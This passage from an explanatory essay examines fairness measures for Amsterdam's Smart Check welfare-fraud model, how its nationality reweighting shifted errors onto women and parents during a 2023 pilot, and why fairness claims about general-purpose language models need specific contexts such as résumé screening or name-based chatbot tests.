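Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Under this choice, the city could equalize the second row and still leave the third unequal, which isn't obvious from the reason it gave. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the second row to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, it would still have wrongly flagged 13.7/40.3 = 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

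Someone who had seen only group totals could have shown that the model violated equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the gap in flag rates can't exceed the gap in base rates (the shares that did need investigation), but here the flag rates differ by 18.5 points and the base rates by only 12.7. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) generalizes this reasoning with a method that calculates the smallest combination of error and unfairness that fits the published totals. The method is most informative when there are many groups, and its limits can be very loose when there are only two.

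To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't needed investigation. Before the correction, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, both groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate.

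The city didn't try to correct any other gap. Full-time parents who needed no investigation were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and the correction widened that difference.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a problem, but the number rose and the share barely changed. The city shelved the project in late November.

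The cause of the reversal is unclear. Lighthouse suggests that the model's cut-off was too low, since more than half the training cases had needed investigation while the old process flagged only about 7% of recipients. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse reports no margins of error for the gaps in the three-month pilot, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

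The pilot is therefore better evidence that a fairness result can fail to carry over to new applicants than evidence that correcting for nationality harmed women. The result for parents is stronger evidence of a side effect, because it compares the model before and after the correction. The claim in the register could not be checked on new applications, because the model completely replaced the old process in the pilot and left nothing to compare it with.

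### Claims about general-purpose language models

Smart Check made one kind of decision about one population, but a general-purpose language model may score résumés for one customer and answer medical questions for another. A claim that the model itself is fair therefore leaves most of the seven items unresolved. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that none of the usual definitions of fairness can support such a claim.

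Parity compares decisions across groups, but most of a chatbot's answers don't accept or reject anyone. Removing information about sex from the training text is impractical, and it could make the model worse at answering questions where sex matters, such as medical ones. Testing every use separately would mean covering a huge number of combinations of tasks, populations and sensitive attributes.

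The paper argues that some definitions of fairness don't extend to general-purpose models and that nobody could apply the others at that scale. Despite its title, it doesn't prove a theorem like Alabdulmohsin's. Its argument is a strong objection to calling a model fair without qualification, but a much weaker one to a claim about one use. An employer that uses a language model to score résumés has a fixed set of instructions, a cut-off and a pool of applicants, so an auditor can compare selection rates as with any other tool. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did something similar with its pairs of résumés. A fairness claim about this use would also have to name the model version and instructions, because changing either can change the decisions. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations for specific contexts.

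Developers' own evaluations are narrower than a general claim of fairness. For example, Anthropic has reported results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. BBQ covers nine attributes, including age, disability and race, and two combinations of them. It is good at detecting whether a model relies on stereotypes in this kind of question, but a high score doesn't show that the model would select women and men at equal rates when screening résumés.

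OpenAI researchers ran a test closer to everyday use in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024). They gave ChatGPT the same requests from users with different names, and had another language model judge whether differences between the answers reflected harmful stereotypes. For names associated with women and men, the differences reflected harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and more often in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

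This evaluation specifies the population, the attribute and the measure fairly well. However, the overall figure could be low even if the rate for one task is high. A task that makes up 1% of requests and has a rate of 10% would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average, so the results for separate tasks are more useful to someone with a particular use in mind. The second model's judgments also matched people's less closely for race than for gender. Names rarely reveal a disability, so a complaint that ChatGPT gives disabled users worse advice would need a different test.
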